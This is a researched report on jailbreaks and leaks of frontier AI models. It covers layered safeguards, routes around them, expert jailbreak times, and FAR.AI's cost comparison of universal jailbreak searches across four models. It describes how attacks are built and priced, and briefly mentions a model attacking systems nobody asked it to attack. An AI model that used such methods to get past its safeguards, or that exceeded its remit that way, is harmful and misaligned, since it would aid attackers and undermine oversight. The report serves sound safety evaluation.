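# Jailbreaks and leaks of frontier AI models, and the risk of several actors using the same capability at once

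## How several parties can come to use the same AI capability

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google mostly keep these models on servers they control and let customers send requests over the internet, which lets them decide what the public may do with the models. Some frontier models can find software flaws that human specialists have missed, or guide a beginner through difficult laboratory work. Developers try to withhold the most dangerous part of these abilities while selling the rest.

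The restrictions can fail if a user finds a way of prompting the model that defeats them, called a jailbreak, or if the model, or access to it, leaks to people the developer never approved. An ability meant for a few may then reach several parties in the same period, such as a competing company, a foreign intelligence service and a ransomware gang. How likely that is, and how much it matters, depends first on how developers guard a hosted model.

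### The safeguards around a hosted model

Developers stack several imperfect protections so that an attacker who gets past one will meet another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats this "defence in depth" as a core principle of risk management, but notes that attackers still succeed at a high rate. Anthropic lists four layers for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026: safety training, classifiers, access controls and offline monitoring.

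In safety training, or refusal training, the developer trains the model itself to decline harmful requests. This is enough to stop a person who simply asks, but the model keeps the underlying knowledge, and a persistent user can sometimes extract it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company's new model, Astra, refused 91.5% of requests in an in-house set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in twelve still got through this layer, and real attackers can also try methods outside OpenAI's test set.

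Classifiers are smaller AI systems that check requests or answers and block those they judge harmful. They run separately from the model, so talking the model out of a refusal does not switch them off. An Anthropic spokesperson made this point to SecurityWeek when disputing a researcher's post about Fable 5. Classifiers miss some harmful content and block some that is harmless, and Anthropic deliberately sets its own to block some harmless requests as a safety margin. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that a classifier built for biological weapons may do nothing about other subjects. Cybersecurity poses a deeper difficulty, because a request to build an attack on a piece of software may be worded identically whether it comes from a thief or from a consultant the owner has hired to test it.

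Account checks supply some of the missing context. The developer can ask for an identity document, or restrict or close an account that looks suspicious. Anthropic has told users that some functions will require a passport or driving licence, according to TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access 'certain capabilities'*, and OpenAI has Astra refuse a broader range of requests from accounts it rates as higher risk. Such checks make it more expensive to return after a ban, but they can leave basic facts about a customer unknown. When the US government ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to cut foreign nationals off from two models, the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time and suspended access to both for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Resellers can also get around bans by running many accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting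 and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced banned accounts with new ones.

Monitoring after the fact catches misuse that is visible only across many requests. A single prompt asking for careful data analysis looks innocent, but tens of thousands of variations on it from hundreds of coordinated accounts look suspicious. The drawback is that answers the model has already given can't be taken back. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its models for espionage. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* reports that the group targeted roughly 30 organisations and that the company confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. Over the following ten days, Anthropic banned the accounts as investigators identified them.

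### Four routes to a restricted capability

All these layers except refusal training depend on requests passing through systems the developer controls. Outsiders can obtain a restricted capability in four main ways, which differ mostly in whether requests still pass through those systems.

With a jailbreak it does. The user stays on the hosted model and defeats its safeguards by prompting.

An access leak also leaves the model where it was, but people without permission get to use it. This matters because a developer may offer the same model in versions with different safeguards. Anthropic explains that Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of approved partners. An outsider who gained access to Mythos 5 would have much less need for a jailbreak.

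A weight leak happens when a developer loses control of the files that hold a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model. Developers of open-weight models publish these files on purpose, with much the same technical consequences. The UK AI Security Institute notes that basic techniques can cheaply remove the trained refusals, users can disable any additional monitoring, and the developer cannot patch a weakness in a copy it does not host.

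Distillation means training one model on the answers of another, which gives the new model some of the original's abilities. Companies routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions, and a competitor can do it without permission. Anthropic argues that such copies are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. The company has a commercial interest in saying so, but the reasoning is plausible because somebody collecting good answers about programming has little reason to also collect refusals.

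| Route | Who can use it | Can the developer see it? | Can the developer reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | Anyone with an account and a working method | Partly: the traffic is visible, but a good jailbreak may not trigger an alarm | Yes, by fixing the weakness, banning users or withdrawing the model |
| Access leak | Anyone who obtains a way into the restricted service | Yes in principle, if it can tell intruders from approved users | Yes, by closing the way in |
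| Weight leak | Anyone with a copy of the files and enough computing power | No, once the copy runs elsewhere | No |
| Distillation | An organisation able to collect answers in bulk and train a model | The collecting, often; later use of the copy, no | Only the collecting; the trained copy remains |

The last column concerns future use. Someone who has already obtained attack code from a jailbroken model keeps the code after the fix and can pass it on.

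### What a jailbreak unlocks

It is hard to tell from public discussion how easy jailbreaking is. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a safeguards tester at the UK AI Security Institute, pointed out that social media posts make it look trivial while some company papers make it look very hard. This is partly because people use the word "jailbreak" for very different achievements.

A narrow jailbreak unlocks only one specific behaviour, while a universal jailbreak works repeatedly across a whole class of harmful requests, which is why Davies compares universal jailbreaks to recipes. Causing serious harm usually requires answers to many questions, some of which the attacker cannot foresee, so a method that must be reinvented for each question is poorly suited to it.

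Definitions of a "universal" jailbreak vary in strictness. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) sets a very high bar, requiring an automatic or trivially easy procedure that turns any question into one that the model answers as if it had no restrictions. The UK AI Security Institute requires a method that works across a range of malicious requests and yields answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. In a report covering models released up to October 2025, the institute said it had found such a method for every system it had tested. Anthropic said on June 30, 2026 that nobody had yet discovered a universal jailbreak of Fable 5. The two statements don't contradict each other, because they concern different models and different tests.

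How much a jailbreak or leak matters depends on capability gain as well as breadth. Capability gain, also called uplift, is what the jailbreak or leak lets someone do beyond what other available tools already allow. In a draft scale for rating jailbreaks, Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. Assuming no other tool could find the flaw that month, a model jailbroken into finding it would have given an attacker a large capability gain. The same behaviour today would give none, because every scanner detects the flaw.

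The advantage of using a restricted model shrinks as other models catch up. In its report, the UK AI Security Institute drew on outside data to estimate that freely available models lag closed ones by four to eight months. On that estimate, many frontier capabilities would become freely available within a year even without a leak. A jailbreak or leak eliminates the "adaptation buffer", the Institute's term for the time defenders have to prepare before then.

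Clymer and colleagues offer a way of putting numbers on this. Suppose a would-be attacker needs answers to *r* harmful requests and, with an unrestricted model, would work through *Q* of them a day. Let *E*(*r*) be the total time the attacker must spend evading safeguards to get those answers. If *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after *t* days of work, then

*p*<sub>safeguarded</sub>(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*<sub>unrestricted</sub>(*r*/*Q*).

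In words, safeguards leave the chance of success where it was and make it arrive later. Take an attacker who needs 60 answers at three a day. The unrestricted model would take 20 days. If evading the safeguards costs another 40, the same chance of success arrives on day 60, by which time many people will have given up. The expected yearly damage is then

*R* = *a* · *D* · ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*,

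where *a* is the number of attempts a year, *D* the damage from a successful one, and *f*(*t*) describes how long people are willing to persist. The uplift is this figure minus the same figure for a world without the AI system.

In the model, a shared universal jailbreak is much worse than a private one because *E*(*r*) falls towards zero for every reader at once when somebody posts a working method. Clymer and colleagues call theirs a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and they built it to represent lone novices with less than $30,000, so it is a poor guide to what a state could do. Their simulation of a sudden safeguard failure also assumes that news of a jailbreak does not change how many people try. That seems optimistic given the history of security, and dropping the assumption would raise the estimated risk.

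### Why one weakness can serve many parties

"Rival" can mean a competing AI company, a competing state, or a criminal group competing with others. A competing AI company mostly wants a better product. Distillation suits it best, because millions of ordinary good answers are valuable training material, while one dangerous answer is of little use to it. A competing state may want access to particular networks and can wait for it. A criminal group wants money, and even a narrow jailbreak may be enough if the one behaviour it unlocks is profitable. These categories can overlap. Anthropic warns, for example, that foreign laboratories could pass abilities copied from American models to military and intelligence services.

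Simultaneous exploitation means that two or more independent parties use the same capability before anyone withdraws it, repairs it or defends against it. Using the same chatbot does not by itself meet this definition, because one gang might use it to translate emails and another to write malware.

Several parties can use the same capability of a hosted model because they all query the same system. A jailbreak that works for one customer will often work for others, and keeps working until the developer blocks it. Clymer and colleagues expect that many of the people who discover and share jailbreaks after a release will pose no threat themselves, but that novices who could not have found those jailbreaks will use them.

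The same centralisation helps the defender, because a developer that fixes a hosted model fixes it for all customers at once. With ordinary software, each owner has to install the repair, and some never do. However, Anthropic concedes that software flaws are generally easier to find and patch than jailbreaks, and thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully immune to them.

Several things limit how widely a jailbreak spreads and gets used. The finder may report it confidentially, or keep it secret because the developer can study and block a public method. Heavy use can get accounts closed. Even with a jailbreak, an attacker still has to choose a target, judge whether the model's answers are correct and carry out the attack. The UK AI Security Institute cautions that its jailbreak measurements show whether a model complied, which may not indicate whether a novice could use the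 result. But more capable models do more of this work, so the need for skill is a weaker barrier in cybersecurity than it was. OpenAI says that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find and exploit unknown flaws without a person guiding each step.

### Three clocks

Reports of how "quickly" a model fell may be measuring any of three different things.

Expert effort is the number of working hours a skilled tester needs to find and apply a jailbreak that meets the test's standard. Davies uses this measure but calls it "a pretty rough metric". The result depends heavily on whether a usable method is already public, and a novice starting from nothing would need far longer.

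The calendar time between a model's public release and a jailbreak depends on how many people are trying to find one. In *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, the UK AI Security Institute expects both new methods and more attackers to appear once a model is in use. A jailbreak that takes an expert one working day to find might surface on the afternoon of the release or three months later. A thousand amateurs can put in years of combined effort over a weekend.

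The time until a fix is the time between the discovery of a method and the point where that method stops working. Clymer and colleagues describe an imaginary developer that retrains its safeguards on known jailbreaks every 24 hours and allows itself a month to bring a dangerous deployment back under control. In their example simulation, risk crossed the developer's limit three months after a universal jailbreak appeared, so a one-month response was fast enough. They stress that the month is arbitrary and would be too slow wherever a jailbreak lets someone cause large-scale harm within days.

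The risk of simultaneous exploitation depends on the time between a second party obtaining the method and the fix taking effect. The number of hours experts spent finding the method is a poor guide to how long this period lasts. A jailbreak that took weeks to find may circulate quietly for months. Another may take ten minutes to find and be fixed the same day because the developer found it too.

Assessing each case therefore means answering several questions. How quickly did the safeguards fail, and how was that time measured? How many parties obtained the method, the access or the model, and did they have it at the same time? What could they do with it that other tools did not already allow? Could the developer take the capability back from those who had it, or only stop supplying it?

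## How long testers need to jailbreak a new model

Of the three ways to time a jailbreak, expert effort is the easiest to track across models, because the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has timed some of its own attacks and published the results. AISI's testers pose as attackers and try to extract answers that a developer's rules forbid. They work with the developers, who can then fix the weaknesses the testers find.

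The published times range from ten minutes to a little over seven hours. They don't form a simple trend because the tests covered different kinds of harm, and the kind of harm seems to affect the time at least as much as the model's release date does.

### From ten minutes to seven hours

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares two unnamed leading models released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. Both tests concerned biological misuse. Testers succeeded if they found a universal jailbreak that made the model comply with a high proportion of the harmful requests its developer had trained it to refuse.

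Jailbreaking the first model took an expert ten minutes. The second took more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long. Both jailbreaks worked about equally well. The second took longer because it required a new method, while the tester of the first model only had to find and apply a weakness that was already public. AISI expects that a novice would take far longer to develop a similar method.

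AISI credits this progress to several companies adding layers of protection, such as OpenAI's Deliberative Alignment, a form of safety training, and Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which monitor conversations in real time. Companies also put more work into finding universal jailbreaks themselves and fixing them quickly. AISI's joint biosecurity testing with OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to this work and, according to AISI, uncovered dozens of vulnerabilities, including new routes to a universal jailbreak.

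The models' greater capability can't account for the fortyfold increase in effort. Davies recalls that when he entered the field, some people expected smarter models to recognise a manipulative request and resist it without special defences. AISI checked this with data from a public attack competition it ran with the security company Gray Swan, comparing each model's score on a hard science test with how often attacks on it succeeded. The relationship was weak (*R*² = 0.097), so differences in capability accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in robustness. Davies concedes that the science test is a flawed measure of capability and that the more capable models did slightly better.

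If the improvement comes from spending on defences, it should appear only where companies have spent, and AISI's other results fit this. In the same domain of biological misuse, Davies says some companies' recent models took about 30 minutes of work to jailbreak and others' took five hours. AISI has studied more than 30 frontier systems, and the pair with the fortyfold gap is an example of what a determined developer achieved rather than a description of the whole industry.

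### Why biological requests take so much longer

Davies's team needed about five hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse and about ten minutes to jailbreak it for other categories of harm. Because the team and the model were the same in both cases, neither the model's intelligence nor the developer's general competence can explain the thirtyfold difference.

Davies attributes it to dedicated investment in safeguards against a narrow set of requests. For requests outside that set, the model's general refusal training may be the only safeguard. Safeguards can have gaps even within a protected category, and AISI found that models answered some malicious requests without a jailbreak.

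Companies could in principle build the same defences against every kind of misuse, but they hold back partly because those defences would also block legitimate requests. AISI points out that a category with few innocent uses is easier to defend. Few people have a harmless reason to ask how to make a pathogen more dangerous, so a developer can block the topic broadly and inconvenience only some specialists. Cybersecurity is harder because it has millions of legitimate practitioners, and much of their daily work resembles an attack.

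Under the rules described in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report on its GPT-5.6 models, ordinary users may ask for help with debugging, security education and finding flaws in code under human direction. They may not have the model search for flaws autonomously at scale or chain several exploits against somebody else's live systems. OpenAI also argues that broad access to cyber abilities currently helps defenders more than attackers, which gives it a reason to restrict less.

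The monitoring results in the card also suggest that an attacker has more gaps to find in the cyber safeguards than in the biological ones. On OpenAI's own test sets, the GPT-5.6 monitoring system caught 94.8% of high-risk biological material and 80.6% of high-risk cyber material. These figures don't give the miss rate in everyday traffic, because OpenAI deliberately filled the sets with difficult and borderline cases, and the two sets may not be equally hard.

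Tightening the biological safeguards also blocks more harmless requests. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of the GPT-5.6 models, and later its successor, GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio thought a model should refuse, up from 66.2% for Sol, but allowed 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99%. That drop may be tolerable in specialised biology, but a similar one across all programming work would affect far more customers.

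### GPT-5.5: six hours for a cyber jailbreak

By spring 2026, developers had also strengthened their safeguards against the use of models for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* describes the model's safeguards as the company's strongest to date. They mattered because GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of AISI's multi-step simulated cyberattacks from beginning to end.

AISI's expert testers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI supplied for the test. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* adds that it also worked in agentic settings, where the model takes a long series of actions instead of answering one question.

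That last detail makes the result more serious, because an attacker who wants a model to break into a network needs it to keep cooperating through the whole job. OpenAI estimates that meaningful help with cyberattacks takes dozens to hundreds of turns, and argues that devising a separate jailbreak for each turn would make the attacker's effort grow exponentially. If each separate jailbreak worked 95% of the time, the attacker would get through 100 consecutive turns only about 0.6% of the time (0.95<sup>100</sup>). A universal jailbreak removes this obstacle, which is why OpenAI worries about universal jailbreaks much more than about those that work on a single task.

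"Universal" here means that the jailbreak worked on every request in a list that OpenAI drew up. This doesn't prove that it would have worked on every possible cyber request, but OpenAI had good reason to include the requests it most wanted to block.

OpenAI responded with several updates to its safeguards, but AISI couldn't verify how effective the final version was because of a configuration problem in the deployed system. The updates may have worked. Nobody can tell from the public record whether the six-hour jailbreak would have worked against the GPT-5.5 that customers used.

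These six hours were for cybersecurity and the earlier seven were for biology, so the similar times don't show that safeguards had stopped improving. Davies didn't list the "other harmful categories" that took ten minutes to jailbreak, but if they included cybersecurity, six hours would be a large improvement in that domain. Cyber safeguards in spring 2026 would then have been roughly as strong as the best biological safeguards were in 2025.

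### GPT-5.6 Sol: a jailbreak in every round

OpenAI released the GPT-5.6 models widely on July 9, 2026, after a limited preview. The company said that the cyber safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol blocked about ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on earlier models. The new safeguards included activation classifiers, which monitor the model's internal activity while it writes an answer and can pause it for a further check. With the surrounding systems switched off, Sol resisted jailbreaks about as well as GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's tests, so nearly all the extra protection had to come from those systems.

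OpenAI tested the combination in three ways. It first ran an automated search for universal jailbreaks. The search used more than 700,000 A100-equivalent GPU-hours, or about 80 years of work for a single Nvidia A100 chip. OpenAI then tried the best jailbreak from this search on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks, and counted how many tasks an attacker could complete.

| Condition | CyberGym tasks solved |
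|---|---|
| No jailbreak, blocking off | 83.6% |
| Jailbreak, blocking off | 83.0% |
| Jailbreak, blocking on, before repairs | 10.0% |
| Jailbreak, blocking on, after repairs | 0% |

The first two rows show that the jailbreak barely affected the model's ability. The third row shows that the safeguards already stopped most of the attack when OpenAI found it. The last row shows that the repairs stopped the rest, though the zero applies only to this jailbreak.

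Four private testing organisations also attacked the safeguards for more than a month, starting on June 3. They could see much more than a customer can, including the monitoring system's reasoning and immediate feedback on how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. OpenAI says it dealt with all their findings before launch.

AISI had similar privileges, known as grey-box access, and also received the exact wording of the policies that the monitoring system enforces. In each round, AISI reported jailbreaks, OpenAI improved the system and AISI attacked again. AISI found universal jailbreaks in the cyber domain in every round up to the card's publication. Some let the model carry out long agentic tasks, such as discovering vulnerabilities and developing exploits, apparently without weakening its offensive skills. OpenAI writes that AISI often developed the jailbreaks "within hours", but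 doesn't give the number of rounds or a time for each.

OpenAI worked to reproduce and mitigate the jailbreaks that AISI reported before launch. AISI still expects further testing to find similar ones, which is a worse outlook than the zero in the table suggests. A developer can block a particular jailbreak without removing the weakness that made it possible, so a skilled attacker may need only a variation. The card doesn't date AISI's rounds, so it's unclear whether AISI attacked the system before or after the repairs that followed the automated search. Either way, that search missed jailbreaks that a few people could find in hours, despite the enormous amount of computing it used.

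These results also became public late. The safeguards section of OpenAI's card for the limited preview described the automated search and its result of zero, but didn't mention any jailbreaks by AISI. Anyone who read only that card would have had a better impression of the safeguards than readers of the July version.

### GPT-6 Astra: no qualifying jailbreak, and no published time

For Astra, which followed in September 2026, OpenAI strengthened both the model's own resistance to jailbreaks and the systems around it. Four private organisations again tested the safeguards, and this time none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria.

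Some of this apparent improvement over GPT-5.6 is probably real, but the criteria also differed. Jailbreaks reported against earlier models no longer produced qualifying results on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. For GPT-5.6, a method passed the first screening if it produced forbidden answers on several examples. For Astra, OpenAI describes a two-stage assessment of whether the jailbreak gets past the company's policies and then how much of the model's ability survives. A method that extracted some forbidden text but made the model less capable could therefore have counted as a finding in July but not in September. OpenAI's internal testers, who could see the model's reasoning, did find new jailbreaks that got it to help develop exploits, and the company added mitigations.

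The amounts of computing are also hard to compare. OpenAI reports about 200,000 GPU-hours for one measured part of the Astra search. The earlier figure was 700,000, but the new one leaves out the computing used by the attacking models, and OpenAI says its newer automated attackers achieve more with the same resources.

The rise in OpenAI's in-house refusal rate, from 59% for Sol to 91.5% for Astra, may partly reflect how OpenAI chose the prompts. OpenAI warns in the Astra card that it built one fixed set of jailbreak prompts specifically to defeat earlier models, so those models are expected to score lower on it. The 59% may come from prompts of this kind. Training against the same attacker could also inflate Astra's score, so OpenAI took half the prompts in that set from an attacker it had not used in training, and Astra still refused at a high rate.

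A refusal rate is also a poor measure of how well a model withstands repeated attempts. If each attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be about 59%. Real attempts aren't independent, and classifiers would stop some of them. But repetition still raises the odds of a jailbreak, so OpenAI also runs tests that a model passes only if it withstands every attack in a set number of attempts. Astra improved on its predecessors in these tests as well.

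None of this gives a time for an expert jailbreak to compare with the earlier ones. AISI's list of its posts, which runs to October 26, 2026, has no title announcing a timed safeguard test after GPT-5.5. A September post on Astra is instead about whether the model attacks systems that nobody asked it to attack. AISI's findings on GPT-5.6 appeared in OpenAI's card, so the lack of a post doesn't mean that AISI had stopped testing.

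| Model | Harm domain | Testers' access | What counted as success | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed, the earlier of two | Biological | In partnership with developers; details unpublished | Universal jailbreak with a high compliance rate | 10 minutes |
| Unnamed, six months later | Biological | As above | As above | Over 7 hours |
| Unnamed model in Davies's talk | Biological | As above | Universal jailbreak | About 5 hours |
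| The same model | Other harmful categories | As above | Jailbreak for those categories | About 10 minutes |
| GPT-5.5 | Cyber | OpenAI supplied the malicious requests | One method that worked on all of them, including agentic tasks | 6 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Cyber | Grey-box: policy wording, monitor's reasoning, classifier labels | Universal jailbreaks, some allowing long agentic tasks | "Often" within hours, in every round |

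### Claims made soon after a launch

Whenever a company releases a model, people claim to have jailbroken it much faster than this. Three groups claimed to have jailbroken GPT-5 within a day of its release in August 2025. In February 2026, a security company claimed to have jailbroken Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in 30 minutes. Such claims attract attention because they seem to contradict developers' statements that they tested their safeguards carefully.

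Davies says that a model usually looks very robust in its system card, and then people on social media quickly post something toxic that it wrote. Often the two don't conflict, because the card may concern biological weapons and the post something the company barely guarded against. His own team needed only ten minutes to jailbreak one model in its less protected categories. A claim to have jailbroken a model in 30 minutes, or in one day, is therefore unremarkable unless the claimant says what kind of harmful content the model produced.

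If the claimed 30-minute jailbreak of Opus 4.6 was in a heavily defended domain, the claim would be more important. It would still be believable, since Davies's team broke some recent models in about that time. It would then matter whether the method worked across many requests and whether the answers were correct. A model can confidently write a page of dangerous-looking chemistry that would fail in a laboratory, and a screenshot won't show whether the chemistry works. AISI's accuracy requirement avoids part of this problem.

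The GPT-5 claims give calendar time since release, so a group that succeeded "within a day" might have worked for only twenty minutes. AISI's testers had also worked with OpenAI on GPT-5, and Davies says they found, reported and helped to fix several attacks, so it is not surprising that outsiders could find more.

Commercial interest is another reason for caution. A company that sells protection for AI systems gains customers when a famous model appears to fail, and gains more if the model fails quickly, though this doesn't make the company's result false. Developers have the opposite incentive, and OpenAI's best-looking numbers come from tests it designed. In both cases, the practical remedy is for someone without a stake in the result to repeat the test. Unless someone has done so, and the claimant has stated the domain and the standard of success, a jailbreak time reported on launch day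 doesn't belong in the same series as AISI's times.

### What an hour of expert effort measures

AISI's hours measure how much work a skilled team needed to defeat a particular set of safeguards for a particular kind of harm. Most published figures describe a single search, so luck plays a part. If a tester had the same chance of success in every hour, then for two equally well-defended models the probability that the second took at least *k* times as long as the first would be

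*P* = 1/(1 + *k*).

A doubling would happen by chance one time in three, so the gap between six hours and seven is not evidence that the models differ. The increase from ten minutes to seven hours (*k* = 42) would happen by chance about 2% of the time, so it probably reflects a real difference, particularly since the second model also required a new method. The 2% figure is a little too low, both because AISI chose that pair as an illustration, and striking pairs are easier to find among many tests, and because real searches tend to begin with known methods, which work quickly or not at all.

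The attackers improve as well. Davies says that his team has responded to each advance in defence with more sophisticated attacks, and in February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The time needed for a jailbreak could therefore stay constant at several hours even if defences improve considerably. Those hours could also include much less expert work than before if a program runs most of the attack.

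A lone criminal would probably need longer than the published hours. AISI's testers on GPT-5.6 could see how the classifiers had labelled each attempt and adjust the next one, while an ordinary user sees that a request has failed but not which layer stopped it. An ordinary user also risks losing the account, because OpenAI reviews accounts that reach certain risk thresholds and may restrict or ban them. Six hours of repeated forbidden cyber requests is the sort of pattern it looks for. Testers who work by agreement with the company may not face this risk. A criminal without the testers' experience would have to start again after each ban and might give up.

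Criminals as a group could take less time than testers, because many more people can try after release and the first to succeed can share the method. So AISI's six-hour result can't be used to predict when a ransomware gang will have the same jailbreak.

People also might not know when that date had passed. AISI reports its jailbreaks to the developer, and security companies advertise theirs, but a gang or an intelligence service would have good reason to keep a jailbreak secret, so these figures would not include it.

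## What a jailbreak costs on rival models and how much ability it unlocks

Several companies sell frontier models, and an attacker can avoid the best-defended one. In July 2026, FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, compared the companies by trying the same attacks on each model and reported the results in dollars.

### The same 1,500 attacks on four models

FAR.AI tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes five domains of harm: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Each domain had 72 harmful requests. Half asked for technical details with little or no innocent use, and half openly stated a harmful aim.

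FAR.AI broke known jailbreaks down into 67 components, most from public sources, and recombined them into complete attacks. A program assembled 1,000 attacks at random, and an experienced red-teamer assembled another 500. To save money, the team first tried each attack on eight requests per domain and ran the full set of 72 only for attacks that kept working. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than 75% of a domain's requests.

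| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided attacks | Cost per jailbreak found by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found; estimated at $14,200 or more |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found; estimated at $14,200 or more |

More than three-quarters of the expert's attacks worked as universal jailbreaks in at least one domain on Grok 4.5, and nearly half did on Gemini 3.1 Pro. A group that tried 50 of the random attacks would have about a 96% chance of finding a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 and a 60% chance for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Several groups with a similar toolkit could therefore each find a jailbreak independently, and a developer that blocked one might leave the others working.

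FAR.AI's press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), adds the random and expert counts and reports 448 "distinct" universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Calling them "distinct" is generous, because attacks built from the same 67 components can be minor variations on one idea.

In another respect, the counts may be too low. Automated graders checked whether each answer complied with the request, stayed on the subject and contained enough of the harmful detail. When people reviewed 600 answers, they found that the graders had missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks but counted only 2.3% of the failed ones as successes.

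*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, describes the $58 attack on Grok 4.5 as working in every domain tested. The technical report contradicts this for biology. Neither search found a universal biology jailbreak for Grok 4.5, and the random search found none for Gemini 3.1 Pro. However, the human check showed that the graders missed a third of successful biology jailbreaks. At that rate, an attack that worked every time would score only about 67% on average, below the threshold for a universal jailbreak. Finding none is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, although detecting one was still possible, since the expert's attacks produced ten on the older Grok 4.3.

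Other results from the same tests do suggest that all four companies guard biology especially carefully. When FAR.AI sent the harmful biology requests without any jailbreak, the companies' systems blocked between 81% and 100% of them before the model began to answer. Google's and SpaceXAI's systems blocked none of the cyber requests at that stage, leaving the model to refuse them. AISI's testers had also found stronger protections for biology than for other harms.

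Newer models were not always safer. Grok 4.5 had none of its predecessor's ten biology jailbreaks, but in each of the other four domains it had about as many jailbreaks as its predecessor or more.

### Where the dollar figures come from

The $58 and $278 figures are averages, calculated by dividing what FAR.AI spent on random attacks against each model by the number of universal jailbreaks those attacks produced. This implies that the team spent about $3,700 on Grok 4.5 and $5,000 on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

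A real attacker needs only one jailbreak, and an average treats ten versions of the same trick as ten discoveries. Timm and colleagues therefore made a second estimate for an attacker who tries one candidate at a time. This attacker tests each candidate on eight requests, drops it if it fails on more than half, tests the survivors on 103 requests in all, and stops at the first one that proves universal. The expected cost is

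*C* = *c* · [8 + *s* · (103 − 8)] · (*N*/*W*) · *R*,

where *c* is the average price of one attempt and *s* the share of candidates that survive the first test. *N* is the number of candidates FAR.AI tried, and *W* is how many of them it would expect to pass both tests. *R* is a correction for near-duplicates, equal to 1 when the successful attacks are all different and higher when they overlap. The bracket gives the average number of attempts per candidate, and *N*/*W* the number of candidates the attacker goes through before succeeding.

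In an invented example, an attempt costs ten cents, a tenth of candidates survive the first test, 20 in 1,000 would pass both tests, and *R* is 1.5. The attacker makes 17.5 attempts on each of 50 candidates, which costs $87.50, or about $131 after the correction.

With FAR.AI's real data, this method gives prices of $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the domain. These ranges exclude biology. The two methods rank the models in the same order but can rank the domains differently. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* prices a cyber jailbreak of Grok 4.5 at $24 and calls cyber the model's weakest domain, while the second method makes cyber the most expensive of the four. The prices are therefore useful for comparing models that are far apart in price, but not for estimating the cost of a particular attack. They also apply only to an attacker who already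 has FAR.AI's toolkit.

For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, *W* is zero and the formula gives an infinite cost. FAR.AI instead asks how common universal jailbreaks could be without the search having found any. If a fraction *p* of candidates were universal, the chance of missing them all in *N* tries would be

(1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup> ≈ e<sup>−*pN*</sup>,

which falls to 5% when *pN* is about 3. So FAR.AI sets *W* to 3. After 1,000 failures, for example, it can be 95% confident that fewer than three candidates in 1,000 would work, and an attacker would on average have to go through at least 333 of them. FAR.AI prices such a search at $14,200.

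The $14,200 figure is a lower limit on the average cost, and a lucky attacker could pay much less. If three candidates in 1,000 worked, the chance of finding one among the first 100 would still be 26%. FAR.AI gives the same figure for every model and domain in which it found nothing. It also uses that figure for an attacker who skips the cheap first test, who should pay several times as much per candidate. The figure is best treated as a rough common limit, and we can't use it to tell whether Fable 5 or Sol is harder to jailbreak. It covers only attacks built from FAR.AI's components.

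### Why GPT-5.6 Sol held here but not against AISI

FAR.AI tested Sol in the week of July 13, 2026, and found no universal jailbreak, although AISI's experts had found one in every round of their testing. GPT-5.5 also withstood all of FAR.AI's attacks, though AISI had jailbroken it too.

The main reason is probably that FAR.AI fixed its attacks in advance. It left out methods that adjust an attack according to the model's responses, because running these for every model and request would have cost too much. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that such methods can be particularly effective against the most robust models. AISI's testers could adapt their attacks to Sol, and their inside knowledge of its safeguards helped. OpenAI had also worked to block the jailbreaks that AISI's testers reported, so even those might have failed by the time FAR.AI ran its tests.

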